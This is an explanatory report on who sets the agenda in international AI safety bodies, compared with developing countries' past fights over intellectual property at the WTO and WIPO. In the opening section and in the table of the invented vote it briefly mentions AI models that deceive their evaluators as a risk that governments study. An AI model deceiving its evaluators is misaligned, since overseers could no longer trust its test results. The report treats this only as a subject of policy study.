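# Who sets the agenda in international AI safety bodies, and what gets left off

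## What are the international AI safety bodies, and what is their agenda?

International AI safety bodies are forums where governments and the experts they appoint discuss and study the risks of AI and sometimes agree on how to handle them. Most date from 2023 or later. The United Kingdom held the first global AI safety summit in November 2023. Several governments then founded technical institutes to test advanced models, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global meeting on AI governance. Older organisations also wrote principles for AI, including the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

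An international body's agenda is the short list of matters it will discuss, study or negotiate, as distinct from what it decides about them. A government whose main worry never reaches the list may see little reason to accept the body's authority or carry out its agreements. For decades, developing countries complained that their main concerns were left off the agenda on intellectual property. Their complaints centered on TRIPS, the 1994 World Trade Organization agreement that set minimum standards for patents and copyright.

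### Seven bodies and instruments

By October 2023, the advocacy group Global Partners Digital had found more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance (cited in Sengupta 2026, *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*). Governments have added others since. The table lists the seven bodies and instruments that matter most for this report.

| Body or instrument | Start | Members | Can it bind a state? | What it produces |
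|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | November 2023, Bletchley Park | Governments, companies and others whom the host invites | No | A declaration at each summit |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"; until December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) | May 2024 | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | No | Shared methods for testing advanced models |
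| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel") | August 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | No | An annual report and thematic briefs |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the Dialogue") | August 2025; first session July 2026 | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | No | Exchange of policies and practice |
| G7 Hiroshima process | May 2023 | The G7 | No | Guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers |
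| OECD AI principles | 2019 | OECD members and other states that adhere | No | Five principles for trustworthy AI |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Yes, if it ratifies and once the treaty is in force | Duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

The convention is the only treaty in the table. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists one, by the European Union on 15 May 2026 (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) calls the international response as a whole "overwhelmingly non-binding". This makes the agendas more important, because a body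 without legal force can still direct officials' time, research money and public attention, largely through its choice of subjects.

The Network and the G7 are club forums, in which the founders or the host choose who takes part. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) names the Network's ten members, which include neither China nor India, although India announced its own safety institute in January 2025 and hosted the 2026 summit. The Dialogue is a universal forum, open to all states on formally equal terms. Its first session, in Geneva, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to the Swiss broadcaster La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Panel mixes the two designs, because the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, appointed it, but only 40 people sit on it. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists experts from all five UN regions, with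 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

The bodies differ in agenda as well as membership. At Bletchley, governments concentrated on model risk, meaning danger from what a model can do, such as deceive its evaluators or help with a biological or cyber attack. The Network still works on model risk, but the summits have moved away from it. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity in 2024, France chose AI in the general interest as its theme in 2025, and India organised the 2026 meeting around "People, Planet, and Progress". The Swiss government has set two priorities for Geneva in June 2027: AI as a driver of innovation, well-being and social progress, and its reliable and responsible development and use. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

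Themes like these leave more room for deployment risk, which is the harm from using an AI system in a particular place. For example, a welfare office might wrongly cut off claimants, or a medical chatbot might fail in a local language. They also leave room for capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The Panel has the widest remit, covering opportunities, risks and impacts.

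Governments do not agree on which of these lists is right. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) attribute the obstacles to cooperation partly to differences in countries' development and in their goals for governance. They favour a system centred on the UN, and they note that China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would be separate from every body in the table.

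### Agenda power

Agenda power is the ability to put an issue on a body's agenda, keep it off, or set the terms in which members discuss it. Political scientists developed the idea by studying American politics. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider argued that every form of organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, because its rules, habits and membership make some grievances easy to raise and keep others out of politics. He called this the mobilization of bias. His main example was the American system of pressure groups, which he thought served business and the better off.

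Two years later Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used this point to criticize Robert Dahl, whose *Who Governs?* (1961) had measured power in New Haven by recording whose proposals won and lost. They objected that such a record includes only matters that somebody managed to bring to a decision, so it misses the power of a group that can confine public debate to issues harmless to itself. They imagined a professor who decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting and then sits silent, perhaps because colleagues would think him disloyal or because he expects nobody to support him. The minutes of that meeting would show no conflict. Stone (2006), in *Peter Bachrach and Morton S. Baratz. 1962. “Two Faces of Power”*, describes their argument as a third way between the elitists, who believed that a small upper group ran American towns, and pluralists such as Dahl, who saw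 power spread among many groups.

Pluralists replied that nobody can observe a decision that never happened, so a researcher could name any neglected issue and blame its absence on the powerful. One answer is to look for grievances that people have voiced somewhere. This is easier among states than in a town, because governments state their priorities publicly in several forums. If a group of states presses a matter in the General Assembly and it never comes up in a club they don't belong to, exclusion is a plausible explanation. But the club may also have left the matter out because another body already handles it, or because a short agenda lets members get more done.

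### Four levers

Membership is the most visible way to influence an agenda, since a state that isn't a member cannot propose an item. Companies and civil society groups attend many AI forums, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states keep the decisive say over agendas, negotiation and implementation, and that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant forums. Chesterman's review describes a limit to membership's influence. A small number of private companies decide what frontier AI systems to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them, so a state can belong to every body in the table and still have no say in those choices.

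Influence through drafting is harder to see. Whoever writes the first draft decides what the other members must argue about, and they need staff time and allies for each change. In December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US member of the Network, hosted a meeting in San Diego on automated testing of AI models. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guide to benchmark evaluations, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests. NIST may be overstating its own influence, but its account illustrates the usual advantage of arriving with a draft.

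How an issue is defined can settle an agenda before anyone votes. Schattschneider thought the power to define the alternatives was the supreme instrument of politics. After the San Diego meeting, the UK government announced that the network of "AI Safety Institutes" would become a network for "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Britain had already renamed its own institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Sengupta reads that change as a turn towards narrower security priorities and away from wider effects on society. If members define their subject as the measurement of advanced models, faulty welfare systems fall outside it, no matter how many affected countries join. But a new name may only confirm a choice that members made earlier.

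Scientific evidence also shapes the agenda, because officials seldom take up a risk that nobody has documented. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific review, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the latest edition. Its independent experts had full discretion over the content, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists Brazil, Chile, China and India among the countries on an earlier edition's panel, so the nominating countries are a much wider group than the Network's members. However, the report covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI, and largely leaves out harms from simpler systems.

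The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now supplies a second body of evidence with a broader scope, and Bengio leads both efforts. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the Panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so its members may report what the science shows but do not tell governments what to do about it.

### An invented vote

A made-up example shows the difference between membership and drafting. Suppose a body has ten members, and its agenda has room for three of five issues. Each member votes for three, and the three with the most votes form the agenda. Seven members vote for attacks, deception and theft, the first three issues in the table below. The other three vote for attacks, welfare and computing power.

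| Issue | Votes from ten members | Votes from thirty members | On the chair's slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or cyber attacks | 10 (on the agenda) | 30 (on the agenda) | Yes |
| Models that deceive their evaluators | 7 (on the agenda) | 12 | Yes |
| Theft of advanced models | 7 (on the agenda) | 12 | No |
| Wrongful exclusion from welfare | 3 | 18 (on the agenda) | No |
| Access to computing power | 3 | 18 (on the agenda) | Yes |

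Now suppose twenty members join. Fifteen want the agenda to cover attacks, welfare and computing power, and five want it to cover attacks, deception and theft. Attacks stay on the agenda because everybody cares about them, but welfare and computing power replace deception and theft, even though no original member has changed its mind. Supporters of a broad agenda will see this as a correction, while supporters of a narrow one will see two serious dangers dropped because most of the newcomers had other worries.

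Suppose the chair writes the list for the ten original members, who can only accept or reject it as a whole. Each member accepts any list that contains at least two of their three favourite topics, because rejecting it would leave the body with no programme. The chair wants computing power on the agenda and proposes it together with attacks and deception. The list contains two of the majority's favourites and two of the minority's, so it passes ten to nil, although only three members would have voted for computing power in an open ballot. Theft is left off even though nobody voted against it.

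A slate of attacks, welfare and computing power would fail by seven votes to three, but seven of the ten possible three-issue slates would pass. The chair can therefore choose among seven outcomes, while an open ballot allows one. The slate of attacks, deception and computing power would also pass unanimously among all thirty members. Tripling the membership replaces two of the three issues under an open ballot, but need not change the agenda if the chair writes the slate. Real bodies are less tidy, and many settle their themes without a ballot. The Swiss government's announcement for 2027 is much closer to the chair's slate than to the open vote.

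### The 118 states that belonged to nothing

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 states belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives and only seven states belonged to all of them. The UN had chosen the body's 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. The statistic is widely cited in discussions of who takes part in AI governance, though the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* credits it instead to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

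The Advisory Body counted the OECD principles (2019), the G20 principles (2019), the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024), the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), the G7 ministers' statement (2023), the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024). A state counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text, and membership of the European Union or the African Union alone did not qualify it. The seven states with a full score were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. Another 68 states belonged to between one and six of the initiatives. The absences clustered by region:

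| UN regional group | States in none of the seven | States in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The choice of sample explains part of this result. Only G7 members issue G7 statements, so no more than seven states could have scored seven out of seven. All 46 members of the Council of Europe took part in its drafting group, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI safety treaty for signatures*, and this helps explain Eastern Europe's near-perfect record. The Advisory Body also left out regional schemes and the UN's own instruments. Including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states supported, would have reduced the 118 to almost zero.

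So the figure is a sound measure of absence from cross-regional groups. It does not show that 118 governments had no forum to discuss AI. Nor does it measure influence over the agenda, because it counts a state that signed a finished declaration the same as the state that drafted it. The Advisory Body also argued that some regions' priorities, such as access to computing power and the use of AI in armed conflict, were scarce on the main agendas because those regions were under-represented. That is a reasonable inference, but a count of members cannot test it. The Advisory Body was also arguing for a UN panel and a UN policy dialogue, and portraying existing groups as exclusive supports that case.

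The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and the Dialogue gives every state at least a seat. The network of AI safety institutes, which was not among the seven initiatives the UN's Advisory Body sampled, has stayed at ten members, with Kenya the only African one. Participation has grown most at the summits. Sengupta reports that 92 countries and international organisations signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Only 75 states had belonged to any of the seven sampled initiatives, so at least 17 of the signatories were international organisations or states that had belonged to none of them. At least 101 of the UN's 193 members did not sign.

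## What happened when developing countries fought over the intellectual property agenda?

When governments began arguing over worldwide patent rules in the 1980s, developing countries already made up most of the membership of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, trade marks and copyright. They were also a majority in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. They still lost the first and largest fight, in the trade talks that produced the TRIPS agreement. Later they won a declaration on medicines (2001), a development programme at WIPO (2007) and a treaty on genetic resources (2024). Each took a long campaign and was narrower than its first supporters had wanted.

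### How patents entered the trade talks

Before TRIPS, countries could largely decide for themselves what could be patented and for how long. Under the main treaty, the Paris Convention of 1883, a government could refuse patents on medicines altogether, so that local firms could copy a new drug and sell it cheaply. More than 50 countries granted no such patents when the TRIPS talks began, according to Carlos Correa (2025), in *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement*. Rich countries had done the same, and Italy introduced drug patents only in 1978. Correa is both a witness and an advocate. He led the commission that instructed Argentina's negotiators, and he now heads the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva.

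In the 1970s developing countries tried to loosen the rules further. They wanted to revise the Paris Convention so that governments could more easily grant compulsory licences, which allow somebody else to make a patented product without the owner's consent. They also sought an international code on the transfer of technology. Both projects reached diplomatic conferences but failed.

The United States, moving the opposite way, brought intellectual property to the GATT in 1982, to the surprise of members who thought the subject belonged at WIPO. Correa thinks the choice was strategic, because WIPO could not punish a country that broke its treaties, whereas a GATT member could retaliate against another's exports. The GATT also covered many kinds of goods, so a government that wanted stronger patents could offer access to its market for clothing or sugar in return.

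John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos call this tactic forum shifting. In *Global Business Regulation* (2000) they describe three versions: a state moves an issue to another organisation, leaves an organisation, or pursues the same agenda in several at once. The tactic gives a strong state another chance whenever it loses. A weak state can propose a move, but it can seldom make other states follow.

American companies supplied much of the argument. In 1986 Pfizer and IBM led about a dozen firms in founding the Intellectual Property Committee, which joined European and Japanese business federations in 1988 to publish a detailed plan for a GATT agreement. They reasoned that weak patent law was a trade barrier because cheap copies would fill the market of a country without patents before the inventor tried to export there. Firms answering a US International Trade Commission survey put their resulting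 losses for 1986 at $23.8 billion, though they had an interest in a large figure. Correa disputes part of this account, arguing that American chipmakers lost ground to Japan because Japanese firms had improved the manufacturing equipment, and that copying had little to do with it.

The dispute over whether to discuss intellectual property came to a head in September 1986, when ministers met at Punta del Este in Uruguay to launch a new round of trade talks. India and Brazil led a group of ten developing countries that wanted to keep intellectual property, services and investment off the agenda. Delegates from Colombia and the European Communities found a compromise in two paragraphs, one on protecting intellectual property and making new rules "as appropriate", and the other on a framework for trade in counterfeit goods. Developed countries read the text as a mandate for a full agreement on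 patents, trade marks and designs, while developing countries read it as permission to talk about counterfeits, a view they held for more than two years. Brazil's ambassador, Rubens Ricupero, said the real aim was to freeze the rich countries' lead. Developing countries accounted for about 6% of the world's research and development at the time.

Their resistance ended under two kinds of pressure. At a review meeting in Montreal in December 1988, which Correa attended, developed countries made clear they would concede nothing on agriculture and textiles without an agreement on intellectual property. Meanwhile, the United States was using Section 301 of its trade law, which allows it to retaliate against practices it considers unfair. In October 1988 it put 100% duties on about $39 million of Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant drug patents. Congress had just added a procedure called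 Special 301, under which the US trade representative publishes a yearly list of countries with inadequate intellectual property protection. In April 1989 negotiators agreed that the talks would cover standards for patents and other rights. The first Special 301 lists, published a month later, named both Brazil and India.

Developing countries presented their own text, with help from UNCTAD, only in May 1990, after the United States, the European Communities, Japan and Switzerland had been exchanging drafts for some time. Much of the bargaining took place in small groups, a practice that trade diplomats call the "green room" after a conference room at the GATT's headquarters. Drahos describes the TRIPS talks as widening circles, in which the United States and Europe settled a position, then brought in Japan, then Canada and a few other rich countries, then a mixed group that included some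 developing countries, and only then the full negotiating group.

Negotiators' expertise was as unequal as their access. Correa remembers junior diplomats from developing countries negotiating with the director of the US Copyright Office or the head of Japan's patent office on subjects the diplomats barely knew. His account of one clause shows how developed countries could keep control of the text. Developing countries proposed a principle that members may take measures to protect public health and nutrition. Developed countries accepted it but added that such measures must be consistent with the rest of the agreement, which left unclear how much the principle allowed.

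The final agreement required patents of at least 20 years in almost every field of technology, including medicines. For the first time, countries that broke international rules on intellectual property could face binding dispute settlement and trade sanctions. Developing countries received extra time to comply, mostly until 2000, and a promise of technical help.

### Bargain or coercion?

Scholars and negotiators still disagree about whether developing countries made a deal or gave in to a threat. Correa thinks coercion explains the outcome better than negotiation between equals. He quotes Susan Sell, an American political scientist, who wrote that global firms acting through the US government "largely captured" the process. Drahos thought the TRIPS talks failed his test for democratic bargaining, which has three conditions: negotiators must represent all the relevant interests, they must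 understand the consequences of the possible outcomes, and no party may coerce another.

Others emphasise what developing countries gained. Rich countries agreed to phase out their quotas on clothing imports by 2005 and to bring farm trade under common rules. *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (2015), a WTO collection of negotiators' recollections, includes accounts of alliances that changed from issue to issue, with Europe and the United States disagreeing over the protection of place names such as Champagne. With New Zealand's support, developing countries also kept out a rule giving drug companies exclusive rights over their test data, and they avoided a duty to set up special courts for intellectual property.

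Whether a country was coerced depends largely on what it could expect if it refused. A state that withholds a new benefit is bargaining in the ordinary way. But the clothing quotas were an exception to normal GATT rules, so developing countries were arguably making concessions to remove a restriction that should not have been there. The duties on Brazilian goods are a plainer case of coercion, because they made Brazil worse off until it promised to change its law. At the end of the negotiations, countries could not refuse patents alone, because they had to accept the WTO agreements as a package, like the chair's slate in the previous section's invented vote. The United States and the European Communities were leaving the old GATT, so a country that stayed out of the WTO risked losing its guaranteed access to their markets.

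Both accounts are therefore partly right, and the coercion account is strongest for 1988 and 1989, when countries were still disputing what to discuss. Many developing countries hoped that a multilateral agreement would end unilateral pressure, but the United States still applies it through its Special 301 list.

### Doha: patents become a health issue

The next fight was over AIDS medicines. In 2000 patent holders charged more than $10,000 for a year of antiretroviral treatment, and early in 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350. Medicines Law and Policy's *World Trade Organization Members Embark on Review of the TRIPS Agreement* explains that Indian firms could make such copies because India did not have to grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, but that patents elsewhere often kept the copies out of the countries that needed them. When South Africa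 passed a law to bring in cheaper medicines, 39 drug companies sued its government. They dropped the case in April 2001 after a worldwide outcry. Lisa Forman (2008), in *"Rights" and wrongs*, argues that the case transformed attitudes to AIDS treatment in Africa and weakened the claim that strict patent rules were necessary.

African governments asked members of the WTO council that oversees TRIPS to declare that the agreement, as written, left them free to protect health. The coalition, though "lacking obvious power", made large gains against the drug companies and their home governments. *Reframing the issue* (Odell and Sell, 2006) attributes this mainly to how the coalition presented patents. In the 1980s companies had framed patents as a trade issue and copying as theft. The coalition framed them as a matter of life and death for patients, and few governments wanted to oppose that in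 public. In October 2001, after letters containing anthrax killed several Americans, the US government itself threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, which made its position harder to defend.

The coalition had also been practising a kind of forum shifting. Laurence Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004) showed that developing countries and campaigners raised patents at the World Health Organization, in UN human rights bodies and in negotiations on biodiversity. Those bodies could not rewrite TRIPS, but they could adopt resolutions and commission studies, which the same governments then carried back to the WTO and WIPO. Unlike the United States, which had moved rule-making to a new forum, its opponents used other forums to build a case to take back to the old one. *A Needle in a Haystack?*, an article on access to COVID-19 vaccines, likewise credits part of the success at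 Doha to human rights arguments made inside and outside the WTO.

Members disagreed over the declaration's title as well as its content. A draft that the Norwegian government published as *Tripstekst til ministererklæringen fra WTO-møtet i Doha* still had both "Access to Medicines" and "Public Health" in square brackets, which meant that negotiators had not agreed. "Public Health", which also covered tests, vaccines and prevention, prevailed. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive reported that there were two rival texts behind the declaration. Developed countries stressed the importance of patents for developing new medicines, while 60 developing countries wanted a statement that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health. This time developing countries had proposed their own text before the final bargaining started.

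The developing countries also stayed together. The United States had offered separate concessions to sub-Saharan Africa and to the poorest countries, which might have split the group. In *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2002), the legal scholar Frederick Abbott attributes the result to developing countries maintaining their coalition throughout the negotiation. Nelson (2016), in *Global IP Governance and African Coalitions*, quotes a senior WTO official: "It is a fact that the Africa Group made a difference." The coalition also had bargaining power. Rich countries wanted to launch another trade round, and failure on this text would have endangered the whole ministerial meeting, according to Nicky Lewis of the news site SciDev.Net. The 142 members reached agreement on 14 November 2001 after an all-night session.

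### What the declaration changed

Under the Doha Declaration, each member may decide the grounds on which it grants compulsory licences and what counts as a national emergency. The poorest countries could also delay drug patents until 2016, a deadline that members later extended. TRIPS already permitted compulsory licences, so the declaration mainly made it harder to accuse governments that used them of breaking the rules. Activists had wanted more, and the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *WTO Declaration on TRIPS and Health "the fight is not over"* carried their complaint that rich countries had kept out the legally binding language most members sought. In 2018, however, a WTO panel treated part of the declaration as an agreement among members on how to interpret TRIPS, which gives that part more legal weight than a political statement.

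The text left one problem unresolved. Under TRIPS a compulsory licence had to serve mainly the domestic market, so a country with no drug factories could issue a licence but had no manufacturer to supply the drugs. Members agreed on a waiver in 2003 and turned it into an amendment in 2005, which took effect in 2017. The importing country must notify the WTO of what it needs, and the exporting country must grant a special licence for that quantity.

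Igbokwe and Tosato (2023) found that countries had used this mechanism successfully only once. After Rwanda gave notice in 2007, the Canadian company Apotex sent it two shipments of AIDS medicines. Apotex said it did not intend to repeat the complicated process, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Efficacy of TRIPS Public Health Amendment in Question at WTO* (2010). At the WTO meeting covered in the article, Argentina, Canada, the European Union, Switzerland and the United States replied that rare use did not prove the system unworkable, because countries had other ways to buy medicines. This is true of AIDS drugs, which Indian firms could export under older rules, but less convincing for newer medicines patented in India since 2005. In 2021 Bolivia gave notice that it wanted to import COVID-19 vaccines from a Canadian manufacturer, but the manufacturer never obtained the licence.

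But the export mechanism is a poor measure of the declaration as a whole. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues counted 176 occasions between 2001 and 2016 on which 89 countries used, or considered using, the flexibilities in TRIPS. Medicines Law and Policy credits the declaration with helping to create a world market in generic AIDS drugs. Still, fear of retaliation limited use of the declaration. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, a UN panel on access to medicines found that many governments had not used the flexibilities because they lacked capacity or faced pressure from states and companies.

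In October 2020 India and South Africa tried to repeat the Doha strategy by proposing a temporary waiver of several TRIPS obligations during the pandemic. The United States opposed the waiver at first and then reversed its position, according to *From Necessity to Flexibility* (2022). Members' June 2022 decision covered only vaccines and did little more than simplify compulsory licensing. By then companies had sold billions of doses. The South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) noted that in December 2025 members remained divided over both TRIPS and their priorities for future work.

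### The WIPO Development Agenda

After Doha, the pressure on developing countries moved to bilateral trade agreements, into which the United States wrote stricter patent rules, and to WIPO, where developed countries proposed new treaties to harmonise patent law. Developing countries also complained about the legal advice WIPO gave them. Critics said the advice seldom explained the freedom TRIPS allowed, and that it reflected the outlook of the companies and patent lawyers who were WIPO's regular clients.

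In 2004 Argentina and Brazil proposed a Development Agenda at WIPO. *WIPO's Development Agenda and the Push for Development-oriented Capacity-building on Intellectual Property* (Carolyn Deere Birkbeck, 2015) lists 14 sponsors, including Egypt, Iran, Kenya and South Africa. The sponsors argued that patents and copyright have costs as well as benefits, that the balance depends on a country's level of development, and that WIPO should weigh both in everything it did. Deere Birkbeck adds that they saw the proposal as a rhetorical tool and a bargaining chip against the new treaties.

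The number of proposals grew to 111. Developing countries wanted to settle the urgent ones and send the rest to a suitable WIPO body. The United States wanted to group them, keep those with broad support and drop the others. *Mainstreaming or Dilution?* (Syam, 2019), a study for the South Centre, traces the process. In 2006 the chair proposed a selection that largely matched what developed countries supported. Many developing countries rejected it, and Kyrgyzstan then submitted it as a formal proposal. The General Assembly decided to discuss 40 proposals from this list at one session and the other 71 at the next. Members accepted 24 of the 40 (60%) and 21 of the 71 (30%). These rates are only a rough guide because members also merged overlapping proposals, but they suggest that the chair's selection influenced the outcome even after members had refused to adopt it.

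The wording of the 45 recommendations, which WIPO publishes in six clusters, shows how far the demands had shrunk:

| What supporters proposed | What members adopted in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Amend WIPO's founding convention to mention development | Bring development further into WIPO's work "in accordance with its mandate" (12) |
| A treaty on access to knowledge and technology | Discussions on how to improve access (19) |
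| A standing committee on technology transfer | Discussions on the subject in "an appropriate WIPO body" (29) |
| An independent evaluation and research office | A yearly review mechanism that WIPO itself develops (33) |
| Independent impact assessments of new rules | Studies of a country's own system, if that country asks (35) |

One recommendation deals directly with control of the agenda. Under it, formal and informal meetings on new rules should take place mainly in Geneva and be open to all members, and members should have a say in the draft agenda of any meeting held elsewhere. It was probably a response to an informal consultation in Casablanca two years earlier, which produced a plan for WIPO's patent committee that developing countries refused to accept.

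Members adopted all 45 recommendations unanimously, even though they disagreed about what development meant. Developed countries thought stronger intellectual property protection was itself good for development, so they believed WIPO was already doing its job. Developing countries meant health, education and industrial growth, which patents might help or hinder. The text neither defines development nor states a purpose. Deere Birkbeck describes the outcome as a strategic compromise that members reached during a crisis. They could not agree on a budget, and WIPO's director general, Kamal Idris, who was facing allegations of misconduct, backed the agenda to win developing countries' support.

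### One committee for development

Members created a Committee on Development and Intellectual Property to carry out the recommendations. It approves projects and debates progress, but Deere Birkbeck found that it had no direct role in WIPO's budget and no regular part in planning the organisation's aid to developing countries. In 2010 members told the "relevant" WIPO bodies to report each year on their contribution. They argued for years over which bodies were relevant, and developed countries refused to include the budget committee and the committee on technical standards. In 2010 developing countries also asked for a standing agenda item on intellectual property and development. Developed countries objected that the committee's whole work was on that subject, and the item was added only in 2017.

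Syam concludes that developed countries used the committee to "isolate" and "contain" the debate. In a later brief, *The WIPO Development Agenda* (2025), he notes that the committee's projects account for less than a tenth of WIPO's spending on development cooperation, and that none of them covers how to use the flexibilities in patent and copyright treaties to gain access to technology. WIPO's other standing committees have stopped reporting their contributions.

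WIPO presents the record more favourably. It says the agenda touches every part of the organisation, and by early 2015 its secretariat was reporting considerable progress. Its catalogue lists 62 approved projects, of which WIPO has completed 44 and absorbed 34 into its regular programmes. These figures count activities and do not show whether any country's health system or industry is better off. Independent reviewers who examined the agenda for WIPO in 2016 thought it was too early to assess its impact.

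Deere Birkbeck and the South Centre both find the results disappointing but explain them differently. In a statement to the committee in May 2026, the South Centre (2026) named resistance by a small number of member states as the primary reason. Deere Birkbeck treats such resistance as a real but background constraint, and emphasises weak oversight by members, poor management by the secretariat, and uneven demand from developing countries. National patent offices, WIPO's main partners in those countries, were often content with the help they received, while health and foreign ministries were more sceptical. WIPO also gets about nine-tenths of its income from fees paid by patent and trade mark applicants, so member governments have little financial reason to watch its spending.

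There is evidence for both explanations. Developed countries did block specific reforms. But Syam himself reports that developing countries took less part in the committee over time, and that Brazil and Mexico were the only ones to submit proposals when the standing item opened. Deere Birkbeck's study covers only WIPO's training and advice, and she judges it against the hopes of 2004, a more demanding standard than the text that members adopted. The agenda also had some success outside the committee. Syam credits an alliance of 18 developing countries, formed in 2010 to press for the agenda across WIPO, with a large part in the 2013 Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to produce and share books for blind readers.

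The dispute over WIPO's purpose reopened in May 2026. The African Group asked for a special report on the WIPO Development Agenda's first 20 years, covering its achievements, shortcomings and gaps. The United States said this would duplicate an independent review already under way. Nigeria replied that "you cannot duplicate a document that has never been written", as Sreenath Namboodiri (2026) reported in *Developing countries call for review of 20 years of WIPO Development Agenda*. The United States then said that development was not WIPO's core focus or mandate. Members agreed only that the African Group would submit a written proposal to the next session.

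The legal argument is less clear-cut than either side suggested. In *Reflections on Development, Developing Countries and the Progressive Development of International Trade* (2011), WIPO's legal counsel, Edward Kwakwa, observed in a personal capacity that the concept of development appears nowhere in WIPO's mandate. The South Centre relies instead on the agreement that made WIPO a UN agency, which gives WIPO responsibility for helping technology reach developing countries to speed up their development.

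At WIPO's annual assemblies in July 2026, the African Group asked for reports on measurable effects, and India wanted all committees to resume reporting on their contributions. Germany, speaking for the developed countries, stressed WIPO's "core mandate" to promote intellectual property protection, according to Third World Network's *Developing countries press for measurable Development Agenda outcomes* (2026).

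### Genetic resources: 25 years to a treaty

One demand, that patent applicants state where their material came from, did become binding law. Companies and universities have sometimes patented inventions that draw on plants or remedies from poorer countries without telling anyone there. In 1995 the US patent office granted a patent on using turmeric to heal wounds, a remedy long familiar in India. An Indian research council challenged it with older texts, and the office cancelled the patent in 1997. The requirement should make such cases easier to detect.

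Colombia proposed a rule of this kind in 1999, while a WIPO committee was drafting a treaty on the formalities of patent applications. Developed countries objected that the matter went beyond formalities. Members left the rule out of the treaty, and in 2000 the General Assembly created a separate committee on genetic resources, traditional knowledge and folklore. This committee began as a discussion forum and received a mandate to negotiate a text only in 2010. The Casablanca plan of 2005 would have sent genetic resources to it and left the patent committee free to work on the issues developed countries cared about. Developing countries refused because the separate committee had no power to make rules, which made it easy to leave their demand unanswered there.

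The separate committee nevertheless produced a treaty, which members adopted in May 2024. It requires patent applicants to disclose the country of origin of any genetic resources on which their invention is based, and to name the Indigenous people or local community that provided any associated traditional knowledge on which it is based. Patent offices do not have to check these disclosures. Governments may penalise an applicant who fails to disclose, but they may not cancel a patent for that reason alone unless the applicant intended to deceive. The treaty creates no right to a share of the profits and takes effect only after 15 states have joined. Syam's 2025 brief counts it among the Development Agenda's gains because one of the 45 recommendations urged faster work on the subject. The campaign took 25 years, compared with 12 for TRIPS from the first American submission to the signing.

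### The four levers in each fight

The table sets the four episodes against the four levers of agenda power.

| Episode | Membership | Drafting | Definition of the issue | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS, 1986–1994 | Developing countries had a majority, but small groups did much of the work | Developed countries exchanged texts for years before developing countries produced one | Copying as a barrier to trade | Companies' estimates of their own losses |
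| Doha, 2001 | A large coalition held together | Developing countries brought their own text | Patents as a matter of public health | The price of AIDS drugs beside generic copies |
| WIPO Development Agenda, since 2004 | Every member could take part, but mainly in one committee | The chair's selection shaped the order of discussion | "Development", with no agreed meaning | Reviews that could not establish impact |
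| Genetic resources, 1999–2024 | Every member could take part in a separate committee | No mandate to negotiate a text until 2010 | Openness about where an invention came from | Particular cases, such as turmeric |

Developing countries had a majority in every case, so membership explains little of why they won some fights and lost others. Their majority mattered most when they were united and could hold up something rich countries wanted, which in 2001 was a new trade round. In 1988 rich countries had the advantage because they controlled access to markets for food and clothing.

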